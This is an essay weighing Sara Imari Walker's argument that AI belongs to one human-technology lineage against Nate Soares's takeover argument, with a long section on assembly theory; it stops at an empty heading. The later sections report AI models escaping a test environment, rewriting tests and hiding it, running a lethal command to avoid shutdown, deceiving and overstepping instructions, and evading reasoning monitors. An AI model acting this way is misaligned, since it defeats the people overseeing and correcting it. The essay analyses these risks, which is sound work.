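# Sara Imari Walker's case against the usual picture of AGI and AI takeover

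## Who Walker is, where she made the case, and the ideas it rests on

Sara Imari Walker argues that artificial intelligence belongs to the same line of evolution as people, and that humans and their technology make up one system. She therefore rejects the idea that a separate superintelligent machine will replace or kill humanity. She does think AI is dangerous in some ways, mostly because of what people may do with it.

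Walker is a theoretical physicist and astrobiologist at Arizona State University, where she is deputy director of the Beyond Center for Fundamental Concepts in Science. As a doctoral student at Dartmouth she wanted to be a cosmologist, but her adviser wanted to work on how life began, and she went along with it. She has worked on that question ever since. Her main project is assembly theory, a framework for measuring how much history an object needs in order to exist. Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, originated it, and the two have developed it together for years. Her book for general readers, *Life as No One Knows It* (2024), presents the theory and argues that explaining life will take new physics. Her views on AI grew out of this work, and she has set them out in one essay and several interviews:

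- Spring 2023: Walker's *AI Is Life* (2023), an essay in the magazine Noema, online by 3 May.
- June 2024: episode 433 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, with a full transcript.
- 2025: episode 136 of the podcast Time Sensitive, with a full transcript, published as Spencer Bailey's *Sara Imari Walker on Making Sense of Life, the Universe, and Ourselves*.
- 9 September 2025: The Generalist's *What Makes Something Alive?* (2025), a podcast recording.
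- March 2026: a recorded interview with Wes Roth, who makes videos about AI.

### The picture she opposes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Many people who worry about AGI imagine it as an agent, a system that acts in the world to reach its own goals. In an AI takeover, AI systems come to control the future against people's wishes. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and people who fear a takeover worry that this work will fail or come too late.

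Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, presents this worry as a story in the scenario *AI 2027*, which he discussed with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. In the scenario, a race between the United States and China speeds up the development of superintelligence and could end in a takeover by misaligned AI. In her conversation with Fridman, Walker described this kind of thing as "some super machine in a box" and called it bad science fiction.

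### Lineage, "life" and "alive"

Walker begins her own argument by objecting to existing definitions of life. In *AI Is Life*, she argues that every attempt to define life wrongly includes or excludes something. For example, a definition that requires unaided reproduction excludes viruses, and one that requires only energy consumption includes fire. A popular definition from a NASA working group calls life "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", and Walker told Fridman that she hates it. She said that no organism sustains itself without an environment, and that a single animal would not qualify because only populations evolve. She also doesn't think life has to be chemical.

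She thinks these definitions fail because they look at individuals rather than lineages. A lineage is a chain of things in which each could exist only because earlier ones did. For example, many-celled eyes could not evolve before cells with light receptors, and ravens could not have existed without dinosaurs and feathers. Walker summarized the idea as "We are our history" in her 2025 talk, *An Informational Theory of Life*.

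Walker extends this chain to technology. Nobody could launch a satellite without knowing the laws of gravitation. Newton could not have found those laws without geometry and clocks that counted seconds, and all of this required the biosphere to first produce a species capable of abstraction. ChatGPT likewise depends on human language, which depends on the human line having split from that of other apes. So the chatbot and the raven are both products of a history about 3.8 billion years long.

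An obvious objection is that engineers design things on purpose, while nobody designed the raven's wing. Walker answers that design and evolution are both selection, and that human choice is a more directed and efficient kind, which evolution produced. This is a very broad use of the word "selection". That isn't a problem if the point is only that AI has a long history, which hardly anyone would deny. It matters more if someone wants to infer how AI will behave from how living things behave, because the two kinds of selection could produce very different results.

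The title *AI Is Life* makes a weaker claim than that chatbots are living creatures, because Walker distinguishes "life" from being "alive." By "life" she means every object that only evolution and selection can produce. Being "alive" means actively carrying out evolution and selection. Her example is a dead cat, which is life because cats come into existence only through evolution, but is not alive. Pencils and satellites are also life in this sense.

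Under Walker's definition of life, "AI is life" is nearly a truism. Language models don't form by themselves on dead planets, so they count as life, and so did the microphones on the table when she talked to Bailey. You can't infer from this whether a model is conscious, has goals or deserves trust. A tiger and a dead cat also both count as life, but they shouldn't be treated alike. Walker told Bailey that she doesn't mean the phrase in the usual way: "I don't think we're building human-like intelligences. It's something else entirely."

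Walker does not always distinguish "life" from "alive" so carefully. Talking to Fridman, she said that language is alive, then that maybe it is only life, then that she didn't know exactly where she stood. She also told him that technologies are now starting to have "this property we call life", which is odd if every pencil already had it. She seems to be reaching for a bolder claim that the dead-cat definition can't establish, namely that the technosphere, her term for the combined system of people and machines, is alive.

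### Assembly theory

Assembly theory is an attempt to make the idea of a lineage measurable in a laboratory. Its central quantity is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when anything already built can be reused. For the word BANANA, for example, the basic parts are the letters B, A and N.

1. Join N and A to make NA.
2. Join B and A to make BA.
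3. Join BA and NA to make BANA.
4. Join BANA and another NA to make BANANA.

That makes four joins, the fewest possible. Building the word one letter at a time, without reuse, takes five. Reuse saves more joins when there is more repetition. A row of 64 identical letters takes 63 joins letter by letter but only six with reuse, because each join can double the row.

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The main experimental paper, *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021), uses the shortest possible route and ignores reaction conditions, so a real synthesis will usually need more steps. The index gives the minimum history an object could have had, and the actual history may have been far longer. Walker likes to say, more loosely, that the index captures the time an object carries within it.

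A high index means little by itself, since one intricate object might be a fluke. The theory therefore adds copy number, which is how many identical copies of the object turn up. If there are many copies of something intricate, Walker told Bailey, then something in the environment was able to produce it, whether a microbe or a person. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, a paper Walker co-wrote, combine the two numbers into a single quantity for a whole collection of objects:

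A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is its copy number, and N is the total number of objects. An object with only one copy adds nothing, because nᵢ − 1 is zero. A hundred copies of an object with an index of 4, like BANANA, give a value of about 54, while a hundred copies of one with an index of 15 give about 3.2 million.

The theory became known for the number 15. Marshall and colleagues first modelled random joining and estimated that molecules with an index between 15 and 20 would form by chance at a rate of about one in 10²³, far too rare for any instrument to detect. They then ran more than a hundred known molecules through a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and records the fragments as peaks. The number of peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the index, so they could estimate an unknown molecule's index by counting its peaks.

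Their test samples included bacteria, yeast, beer, Scotch whisky, granite, coal and the products of laboratory experiments that imitate the early Earth. Some samples were blind, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite. Only material from living things gave readings above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sediment from a bay gave lower readings, so a low reading doesn't show that life was absent. The paper attributes all high-index molecules to "living (or technological) processes", which groups technology with biology. The threshold of 15 applies only to molecules. Walker told Fridman that the number is not universal and that other kinds of object will have other thresholds.

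### Objections to the theory

Few people have answered Walker's argument about AI by name, but assembly theory has many more critics. One group of them says the index is an existing idea with a new name. Compression software shrinks a file by storing a repeated stretch once and pointing back to it, much like reusing NA in BANANA. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) places the index in the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods and reports that other measures perform better on assembly theory's own data. According to *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024), even Shannon entropy, a simple statistic of how unpredictable a sequence is, performs as well as the index or better.

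Kempes and colleagues reply that the index is a different quantity from the compression measures. They give examples where the two disagree, and they offer a proof that computing the index exactly is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. The standard compression methods, by contrast, are fast. Kempes and colleagues also distinguish a short description from a short construction. A brief computer program can print the first 100 digits of the number e, but a chain molecule spelling out those digits would still have to form piece by piece, and before life began there were no computers to run such a program.

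The argument over the mathematics has continued. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt at an NP-completeness proof broke assembly theory's rules, and addresses the general problem for strings. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) approximates the index using formal grammars, which compression researchers also use, so the index and compression are related. Still, the critics seem to be wrong that the index is identical to the fast compression methods. Their more practical complaint stands, because even a mathematically distinct index may be no better than a simple statistic at telling living samples from dead ones. Kempes and colleagues argue that the index should make fewer errors because it has a physical basis. That is a reason to run the comparison, but it doesn't settle the question.

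Some clusters of atoms that form without life exceed the threshold of 15. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, a 2024 paper, examines clusters that form in water and go on to build mineral crystals. Their indices run as high as 21, in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite. A defender could reply that the theory has been tested on covalent molecules, not mineral clusters, but that gives up the simple rule that 15 means life. In later work from Cronin's group, *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (2026), Rutter, Sharma and colleagues used machine learning to infer the index from spectra, and they say that careful calibration would make the predictions more reliable.

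Evolutionary biologists were angry instead about the opening of *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023). This Nature paper, which Walker and Cronin co-wrote, began by saying that scientists had "grappled with reconciling biological evolution" with the laws of physics. Ball, in *Will the assembly theory imbroglio do anything for evolution?*, describes biologists denouncing the paper as nonsense and even as a Trojan horse for creationism. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, was calmer and found merit in the method, but no new explanation of evolution or natural selection.

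Walker told Fridman that she and her co-authors had used familiar words in new ways to describe something new, and that readers had taken them in the old sense. She told Bailey that evolutionary theory works very well once you have a cell, and that assembly theory is about how you get one. That is a real open problem, but it is much narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

### How much of the AI argument needs the theory

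Walker's case about AI depends very little on assembly theory. *AI Is Life* argues from lineage and doesn't use the assembly index. ChatGPT could not have existed without human language, whether or not an assembly index of 15 marks a boundary in chemistry. Someone could reject assembly theory entirely and still accept everything Walker says about where AI came from.

Walker told Fridman that the modern technosphere is the largest object "in time" that we know of in the universe. Only something like assembly theory's assembly index could measure that size. Nobody appears to have computed the index for an AI system, let alone for the technosphere. *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025) reports that molecules remain the most commonly studied case, and Kempes and colleagues mention language and technology only as uses they expect later.

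Anyone who tried this measurement on a language model would first have to choose the basic parts, such as the bits in the model's file, the components of the chips that run it, or the words in its training data. Each choice would presumably give a different answer, and there is no known threshold to compare the answer with. Exact calculation would be infeasible for an object that size, though approximate bounds might be possible. When Walker told Bailey that people are building machines "deeper and deeper in time", she was relying on the history of technology, since no one has yet made the measurement.

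## Why Walker says AI is not a separate agent

AI's long history doesn't show that it can't act for itself, so Walker also needs to argue that AI works as part of something larger and that "smarter than us" is the wrong way to describe it. She doesn't lay out the argument in steps, but five premises recur in her essay, her interviews and a paper she co-wrote.

### 1. Intelligence does not exist in isolation

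In *AI Is Life*, Walker criticizes people for discussing AI systems as if they had no bodies or evolutionary past. She argues that "There is no 'intelligence' in isolation", because new abilities come from interactions between technologies and living things. Language models are one of her examples of planetary-scale computation, since training them takes text from all over the world.

Walker was working on this idea before ChatGPT came out. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, begin with groups that behave intelligently, such as insect colonies that make decisions together, and ask whether a whole planet could do the same. By planetary intelligence they mean collective knowledge that operates across a planet and feeds into how its air, oceans, rock and life work together. They describe four stages:

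- Immature biosphere: life exists but has little effect on the rest of the planet. Earth was like this in the Archean eon, which ended about 2.5 billion years ago.
- Mature biosphere: life reshapes the planet, as microbes did when they filled the air with oxygen, and the feedbacks may help to keep conditions stable.
- Immature technosphere: technology changes the planet strongly, but nobody steers the changes toward keeping civilization going. Earth is here now.
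- Mature technosphere: a civilization deliberately adjusts its technology so that both it and the biosphere can last.

Surprisingly, Frank and colleagues rate the third stage below the second. They think a planetary intelligence has to maintain itself, and industrial civilization is damaging the conditions it depends on. To say when a civilization is unstable, they borrow a ratio from a climate model:

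γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

S is how strongly the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the birth rate without technology, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilization can tolerate. When γ is above 1, people change the climate faster than the planet's own processes do. In one run of the model, the population then falls by half within three centuries.

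The University of Rochester, where Frank works, presents the paper as a thought experiment, and the ratings of the stages are schematic, not measured. Even if accurate, they give little support to Walker's argument about AI. Intelligence in an insect colony doesn't rule out intelligence in a single animal. Frank and colleagues also say that a benevolent dictator arguably wouldn't count as a planetary intelligence, because the control would be local. By the same reasoning, a single AI could be in charge of everything without counting as a planetary intelligence.

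The premise is also true of people, who learn language and arithmetic from others and need food that other organisms made. Yet an adult can form a plan, keep it secret and carry it out, so needing a history and an environment doesn't stop something from being an agent.

### 2. A language model stores the dynamics of human language

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Walker described language as a structure that used to be spread over many human brains. Books could store parts of it, but only as fixed text. A language model stores what she calls the dynamics, meaning the patterns people use to produce new sentences. If you ask one for a complaint to a landlord in the style of Jane Austen, it will write a letter that no book contains.

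Walker compared language models to genomes. The earliest genes probably held little information, and held it messily, while complex cells have genetic systems that they can read and rewrite. She thinks language models are becoming that kind of system for language. She also called each model a crystal of the language at the time the model was trained. Fridman said that "crystallization" implied a limit on what a model could do. Walker said she chose the word on purpose, because each model is fixed even though people keep building new ones.

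The two comparisons are more alike than they seem. An ordinary crystal repeats one pattern, so it holds little information. As Walker explained in The Jim Rutt Show episode *Sara Walker on Life as No One Knows It*, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger predicted that genetic material would be an "aperiodic crystal", which doesn't repeat in this way and so can hold much more information. DNA turned out to fit this description.

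Walker summed up the premise for Fridman by saying "We've actually put collective intelligence in a box." On this view, a chatbot that seems clever is a compressed version of a great many people, not a new kind of mind. She still held a similar view in 2025, when she told Bailey that our language is now accessible "in a dynamic way from a hard drive", and that large language models can confuse people into thinking they have properties they don't.

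This is a good description of a model that has only learned to predict text. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, an automatic check scores the result, and the training makes successful behavior more likely, even if nobody has written that behavior down before. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, by playing against itself with no human games to copy. Language models do start from human text, and people usually choose the tasks, but the models' skills need not be limited to what that text contains.

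The crystal comparison also fits less well when a model works as an agent. The numbers inside it may stay fixed, but it can look things up, run programs and keep notes, so its behavior depends on more than its training. The genome comparison fits better, since selection changes genomes according to results, a little like reinforcement learning. But it does little to support Walker's case, because a genome is more than an archive and helps build an organism that acts.

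### 3. "Smarter than humans" has no clear meaning

Fridman asked how powerful this boxed collective intelligence could become compared with a single person. Walker didn't like the question. She said she didn't know how to talk about "how much smarter one human is than another", and that people usually mean particular abilities or talents.

She then turned to the physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing. In her account of his view, human beings are universal explainers, the first things on Earth able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. No individual understands everything, but no part of reality is beyond human understanding. An AGI would also be a universal explainer, so it would not be a higher kind of mind. A computer might be much better at factoring large numbers, but that wouldn't mean it could understand a wider range of things.

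Walker told Fridman that Deutsch's idea is related to the theory of universal computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In this sense a home computer from the 1980s is equal to a modern data center. The premise leaves out the differences in speed and memory that give the data center's owner an advantage.

The same goes for minds. Suppose an AGI can understand exactly what a good engineer can, but works ten times as fast, and its owner runs a thousand copies. If the work divides up well, the copies do in one day what would take the engineer 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. People can't copy themselves, and raising and educating another engineer takes about two decades.

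Even if Walker is right that "AGI" is a vague term, that doesn't make AI any less powerful. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen also doubted that AGI is a well-defined concept. He sees a continuum instead of a single point at which AGI arrives, but he fully accepts the idea of very powerful AI. Walker is also right, as she told Bailey, that supposedly superintelligent machines can't know everything, but a machine doesn't have to know everything to outdo people at most work.

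She might reply that today's systems aren't explainers. On The Jim Rutt Show she argued that fitting data and making predictions are not the same as understanding. She said that when Kepler was working out his laws of planetary motion, some versions of Ptolemy's older model still made better predictions. She thinks people who use machine learning for science often miss this difference. That is a fair warning about science, but a system, such as a virus, can be very effective in the world without understanding things in Deutsch's sense.

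### 4. AI extends human abilities, as telescopes extended sight

*AI Is Life* extends the lineage of eyes to technology. Biological evolution produced eyes as complex as the mantis shrimp's, which have up to 16 kinds of color receptor where ours have three. Human societies later produced microscopes and telescopes, and now people use algorithms to interpret the data their instruments collect. In *Recursive Worlds*, a talk for the technology think tank Antikythera, Walker adds the Large Hadron Collider, which she calls a giant microscope.

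She asked Fridman whether AI belongs in this series, and clearly favored the answer yes. On this view, people are "enhancing capabilities we have into technologies", and the whole global system is becoming more intelligent without any new level of mind appearing.

The telescope comparison is hard to reconcile with Walker's third premise, because a telescope is not a universal explainer. If an AGI would be a universal explainer, it would be more like a second astronomer than a better telescope, since it could decide where to point the telescope and what the pictures mean.

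The comparison also faces a practical test that didn't exist in 2024. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures the share of real paid freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, run at high effort, scored 41.3%.

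Agents still fail at most of these projects, and people choose the projects and judge the results. Walker could fairly say that AI has extended what a client can do, but an agent that does the job for the client also replaces the freelancer. Walker looks mainly at whole societies, where the extension is easier to see than the replacement.

In her essay, Walker uses a better word for what these agents do, writing that people are now "outsourcing some of the functioning of our own minds". The word is accurate, but it is inconsistent with much of the telescope comparison, since outsourcing normally means handing work to someone else.

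### 5. Technology works at the level of societies, so AI is not a species

The researcher Peter Haff proposed the word "technosphere" for the linked systems of communication, transport and bureaucracy that run on fossil fuels and other energy. Walker uses it more broadly. She told Fridman that it means "the global integration of life and technology on this planet", a system that is both human and technological. In the Antikythera talk, she says language models will become the foundation for many later technologies, as transistors did, and will close off other paths.

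She explained levels to Fridman with the example of American politics. People on opposing sides argue and act individually, but together they produce a larger process that settles problems for the society and can look very different from what any one person experiences. Technologies, she said, "don't live at our level"; they belong to the larger process. She therefore gets upset when people call AI a species, which makes it sound like a rival animal that has appeared alongside us.

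Her other reason is that evolution builds on what is already there. Cells combined into bodies and individuals into societies, and *AI Is Life* presents AI as part of the next such step, "a biosphere becoming a technosphere". The biosphere didn't eliminate its past each time a new species appeared. For example, the system cells use to turn genes into proteins has lasted almost four billion years.

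Walker is right that "species" is a poor word for AI. AI models don't breed, and they run on chips and electricity that many people work to supply. But a part of a system can still act on its own, sometimes against the rest. A cancer cell shares its neighbors' ancestry and blood supply, and it can still kill the body it belongs to.

Fridman brought up a better example from Walker's own book, in which a fungus infects an ant and takes over its behavior. Walker said that the two together are alive in some sense, in a strange symbiosis that is "taking this ant to its death". Her point was that it is hard to draw a boundary around a living thing. But the case also shows that two organisms can form one integrated system while one steers the other.

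In their 2022 paper, Frank and colleagues similarly allow that networks can belong to the human system and still escape the control of individual humans. They are interested in networks that start with human agency but come to "autonomously operate on levels beyond individuals". They have the whole technosphere in mind rather than a single AI model.

### How her view changed between 2021 and 2025

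Walker held the core of this view before chatbots were widely used. In *Sara Walker*, a 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said that AGI would emerge from technology across the planet, with people as part of it. She didn't expect anyone to build "AI in a box". She also didn't think technology would replace people, and suggested they might become something like "the DNA for AI".

That picture is less comforting than she seems to have intended. When Fridman asked whether the AI would be using human communication without controlling it, she asked in what sense he controlled the chemistry in his own body. Chemistry carries on inside a person but doesn't choose where the person goes, and people could likewise survive in this arrangement with very little say.

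By 2024 Walker still rejected the idea of a separate super machine, but she now said there was something in the box, which was collective intelligence. She had also reversed her genetic comparison. In 2021 she compared people to DNA and AI to the organism. In 2024 she compared the language model to a genetic system that stores human language, which makes AI sound much more like a record of us.

In August 2025 she put more emphasis on how these systems differ from us. She told Bailey that the continuity between biology and technology doesn't depend on technology being "a mirror of us". She also speculated that a brain built out of chemistry and taught with the kind of algorithms computers now use would be much more capable than current AI.

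### How far the premises reach

The first and fifth premises are true as claims about what AI depends on, and the second is true of what a model learns from text. The third is correct in that "smarter" is vague, but that doesn't limit what many fast copies of an AI could do. The fourth fit the chatbots of 2024 better than it fits an agent that delivers finished work.

Together they make a good case that AI is not separate in its origins or in what it needs to keep running, but they don't show that it can't be separate in what it does. An AI system could be entirely a product of human history, run on human power stations and still pursue a goal that no human gave it.

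## What she says about takeover, and the alignment argument she opposes

Walker doesn't think AI is safe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, she said the speed of change was scary and listed several uses of AI that she finds terrifying. But she said the story in which a machine gets smart and kills everybody, which she calls bad science fiction, doesn't match any technology people are building.

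### The dangers she accepts

Fridman also asked about the hopeful version, in which a benevolent AI multiplies the GDP of whole countries by ten. Walker said these are human questions, and people won't necessarily hand them over to an AI. In her picture, humans and technology evolve together, and for now people maintain much of the balance. She said the balance would shift to technology only through "some very bad human actors, which is a real risk", or some other dynamic. She started to describe that dynamic but broke off, saying she didn't know how it would play out unless people were trying to push things that way.

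That unfinished sentence matters a great deal, because people who fear a takeover think they know what the dynamic is.

The specific dangers Walker named were deepfakes, AI control of weapons, child sexual abuse imagery, and scams in which a criminal fakes the kidnapping or death of someone's relative. She wants new laws, and guardrails on the technology "to make sure that people don't abuse it". In nearly all her examples, a person uses AI to do harm, so the law can punish that person. Punishing people doesn't help much when a system does something nobody asked for. Guardrails might help in that case, but she described them as protection against misuse by people.

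She also explained all the talk of doom as "our immune response" to the real problems that are coming, in which people scare themselves more than they should and so act sooner. She thinks acting sooner is good, and objects mainly to the words. Earlier technologies frightened people too. Writing disturbed them because the dead seemed to speak, and books did because so many copies might somehow dilute what was in them.

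This history shows that people get frightened of both dangerous and harmless new technologies, so we can't use it to judge whether AI is dangerous.

Walker didn't rule out an existential threat, either. She said that people may not understand how AI threatens them for another century or two, if ever, and that the threats are certainly not the ones people describe now. Her uncertainty about the danger is hard to reconcile with her certainty that one version of it is wrong. She could reply that any detailed prediction about a new technology will probably be wrong. That is a good reply to a scenario like *AI 2027*, which specifies countries and dates, but the general argument for takeover doesn't need those details.

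### The takeover argument

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for many years. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, questioned him about each part of the argument in late 2025. In outline it goes like this:

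1. Developers will eventually build AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. Soares calls this superintelligence. He expects language models alone to level off before that, but he also expects someone to find a better method.
2. Developers don't write such a system line by line. They grow it, by adjusting trillions of numbers until the results are good. They understand the adjusting, but when the finished system misbehaves they can't look up the faulty line and fix it.
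3. Training on hard problems produces systems that act as if they were determined to reach a goal, because a system that gives up easily doesn't solve hard problems.
4. The goals that come out of this process will be related to what the developers trained for, but they won't match it.
5. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after somebody has switched you off. So the system will tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
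6. A system that much more capable than people could get its way against them. Soares thinks the most likely result is that everyone dies.

Soares's main example of determined behavior is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. o1 had to steal secret files from several servers, but the testers had accidentally left one off. Soares says o1 found a way out of the test environment, started that server, and had it output the file. OpenAI had trained o1 mostly on math puzzles, not on hacking.

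Mounk objected that o1 was still doing the job it had been given, just in an unexpected way. He's right that the case doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own. Soares was using the case to show persistence, and he has a separate argument about goals.

That argument starts from human evolution, which in a sense trained our ancestors to pass on their genes. It gave them tastes that worked well enough at the time, including a taste for sugar, salt and fat. Once their descendants had the technology to satisfy those tastes directly, they invented ice cream and birth control. Soares expects AI to have similarly indirect drives. He also cites some coding models that, when asked to fix a program, changed the tests that check it instead. Users reported that one model they told to stop doing this apologized, then did it again and hid what it had done.

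Mounk pointed out that humanity is doing fine despite ice cream. Soares replied that people have drifted from evolution's "goal" in much bigger ways than eating junk food. Someone who really wanted to spread their genes would spend as much time as possible at the sperm bank, but hardly anyone wants to.

The comparison makes it plausible that training will miss its target, but not that the result will be fatal. A superintelligence with slightly odd tastes might still leave people plenty of room to live. Soares's conclusion that everyone would die also requires the superintelligence to be vastly more capable than people and to have goals with almost no place for us. The claim about its goals is the weakest part of his case.

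He thinks people can still shut dangerous AI down if they prepare to, and he doesn't say that doom is inevitable. He thinks it would probably be too late once a system was smarter than anyone at everything, thought a thousand times faster, and was running on computers nobody knew about.

### It doesn't need a new species or an angry machine

Fridman told Walker he worried that people would torture conscious machines. She first took him to mean that the machines might "get angry with us and fight back". Machines do this in a lot of fiction, but Soares's argument does not depend on AIs getting angry. Soares told Mounk that he was talking about behavior and made no claim about what goes on in an AI's mind.

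He compared it to chess. A program that wins many games will defend its queen, because programs that throw their queens away lose. It doesn't have to love the queen or fear traps. In the same way, a system that lets people switch it off halfway through a task doesn't finish the task, so a system can learn to avoid interruption without being conscious or having a survival instinct.

Soares's argument doesn't require AI to be a separate species, either. He did suggest thinking of AI as a strange alien organism, the sort of phrase Walker dislikes, but he could drop it without changing any step of the argument. He and Walker agree that AI isn't much like a person.

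### The step she disputes

Walker disputes that AI will be a separate agent. She thinks the agent is the combined system of people and machines. If she is right, most of Soares's argument does not apply, because there is no separate AI agent that could have the wrong goals.

She doesn't say whether training reliably produces the goals developers intend, or whether a system with other goals would gather resources. She came closest when Fridman brought up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. She said it reflected an "old world conqueror mentality", and that life is mainly about creating new things. But she granted that life needs new sources of energy to expand, and Soares could say the same about an AI with a large project.

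Walker's objection is weaker because Soares expects an AI to gain power through the integration with human society that she describes. A machine with no connection to that society would be much less dangerous. Soares told Mounk that it is wrong to treat the digital world as separate from the physical one. An AI that could get money could pay people to do things, and people will soon be giving robots to AIs as well. He said that some chatbot users already think of themselves as living in symbiosis with their chatbot and pass each other coded messages, often because the chatbot asked them to.

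Her own theory also seems to have room for artificial agents. She told Fridman that objects with a lot of selection in their history are "selecting agents in the universe", meaning that they can choose among possible futures, and she uses this idea to explain free will. In *AI Is Life*, Walker writes that technologies also select among possible futures and build them. Perhaps she means technologies used by people. But if a long history of selection makes something an agent, it's hard to see why a language model couldn't become one, since she says it has such a history too.

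Soares's candidate for the dynamic Walker couldn't name is ordinary commercial pressure. Companies want AI that can finish long jobs without help, and he thinks the persistence this takes can't be separated from behavior that looks self-directed. Somebody could build a very lazy AI that never caused trouble, but it wouldn't sell. Human agency drives this process throughout, as Walker said it would have to, yet nobody involved needs to want a takeover. Climate change, which her essay mentions, is a familiar case of the same thing. People burned coal for heat and power, and the warming was a side effect.

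### Does life keep its past?

Walker's most reassuring claim is that new forms of life build on old ones and don't eliminate them. Much of this is true, but two examples show that it guarantees little.

Her essay mentions the Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.5 billion years ago, when oxygen from microbes called cyanobacteria built up in the air. The microbes used sunlight to make food and gave off oxygen as waste. Walker counts the proteins that carry out this process as a technology. She writes that they radically changed the climate and later helped to make multicellular life possible. The change came entirely from organisms within the biosphere, which shared an ancestry with everything they affected.

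Oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it. Popular accounts often describe an enormous die-off, which is plausible, but microbes leave so few fossils that nobody knows how many kinds disappeared. Some of the survivors' descendants now live where oxygen doesn't reach, such as in swamp mud and animal guts.

So the old lineages survived, as Walker's claim predicts, but lost most of the planet's surface. If people survived the arrival of AI the way those microbes survived the arrival of oxygen, most of us would call it a catastrophe.

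Her favorite bird, the raven, shows the same problem. Ravens carry on the history of the dinosaurs, but tyrannosaurs are still extinct. The biosphere mostly keeps information that living descendants still carry, and it loses individuals and whole species all the time. Walker acknowledges this in her essay, which says that life has sometimes failed to keep the planet in balance, "leading to large-scale extinctions". When Fridman said that complex life depends on predators and prey and that he doubted we could escape this, she answered "No, we can't", and explained that death makes room for things that couldn't otherwise exist. That is a reasonable way to accept your own death, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept the death of everybody.

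A tumor is an example on a smaller scale. It starts when one of the body's own cells mutates and keeps dividing when it should stop. That cell's descendants mutate further, and the ones that divide fastest or best escape the immune system become more common. This is evolution by selection inside one person, and it happens without any plan or hostility.

A tumor needs its host completely and kills it anyway. This is a problem for the argument, which people sometimes make, that AI won't destroy us because it needs us to run the power stations. A clever AI would presumably be better than a tumor at recognizing what it depended on, which might protect people until it could replace them.

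Sometimes the tumor's lineage outlives the patient. Henrietta Lacks died of cervical cancer in 1951, at 31, and cells from her tumor are still dividing in laboratories around the world. If lineages are what count as life, then something of hers has lived on for 75 years, even though the cancer killed her.

### Whether people can still steer

The best reply for Walker is that people are part of this system and can see what is happening to it. Unlike cyanobacteria, which couldn't measure the oxygen in the air and decide to stop, people can test AI systems, pass laws about them and turn them off. Mounk put a similar point to Soares, that people are supervising AI, whereas nobody was supervising our ancestors while they became clever enough to build microchips.

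Soares agrees that people could stop, and he wants lawmakers to protect their ability to do so. He worries that people will see the warning signs and carry on, and that the signs will get harder to read. In staged tests in 2024, some models ran a command that the scenario implied would kill the people about to shut them down. A year later, models were more likely to say that the situation looked like a test and not run the command. Soares admits that nobody knows what was going on inside the models in either year, and that the earlier ones may have been playing a role. But if a model behaves well because it has detected the test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

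OpenAI provided a real case of steering in September 2026, when it dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described two faults in the model: high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

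Jain also said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that some AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization.

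This is some evidence for Soares's claim that persistence and overreach tend to appear together. Walker's 2024 list also did not include this kind of problem, which came from the systems going beyond their instructions rather than from a criminal or a dictator misusing them.

It doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a goal of its own, tried to gain power or resisted being shut down. A model that oversteps to finish its task is more like o1 starting the missing server. The evidence also doesn't show that every new model is worse than the last, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

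Walker could fairly count the decision in her favor, because people noticed a problem and held the product back. But they could do that only because they caught the deception. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try.

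## How others have answered, and who reasons from similar premises

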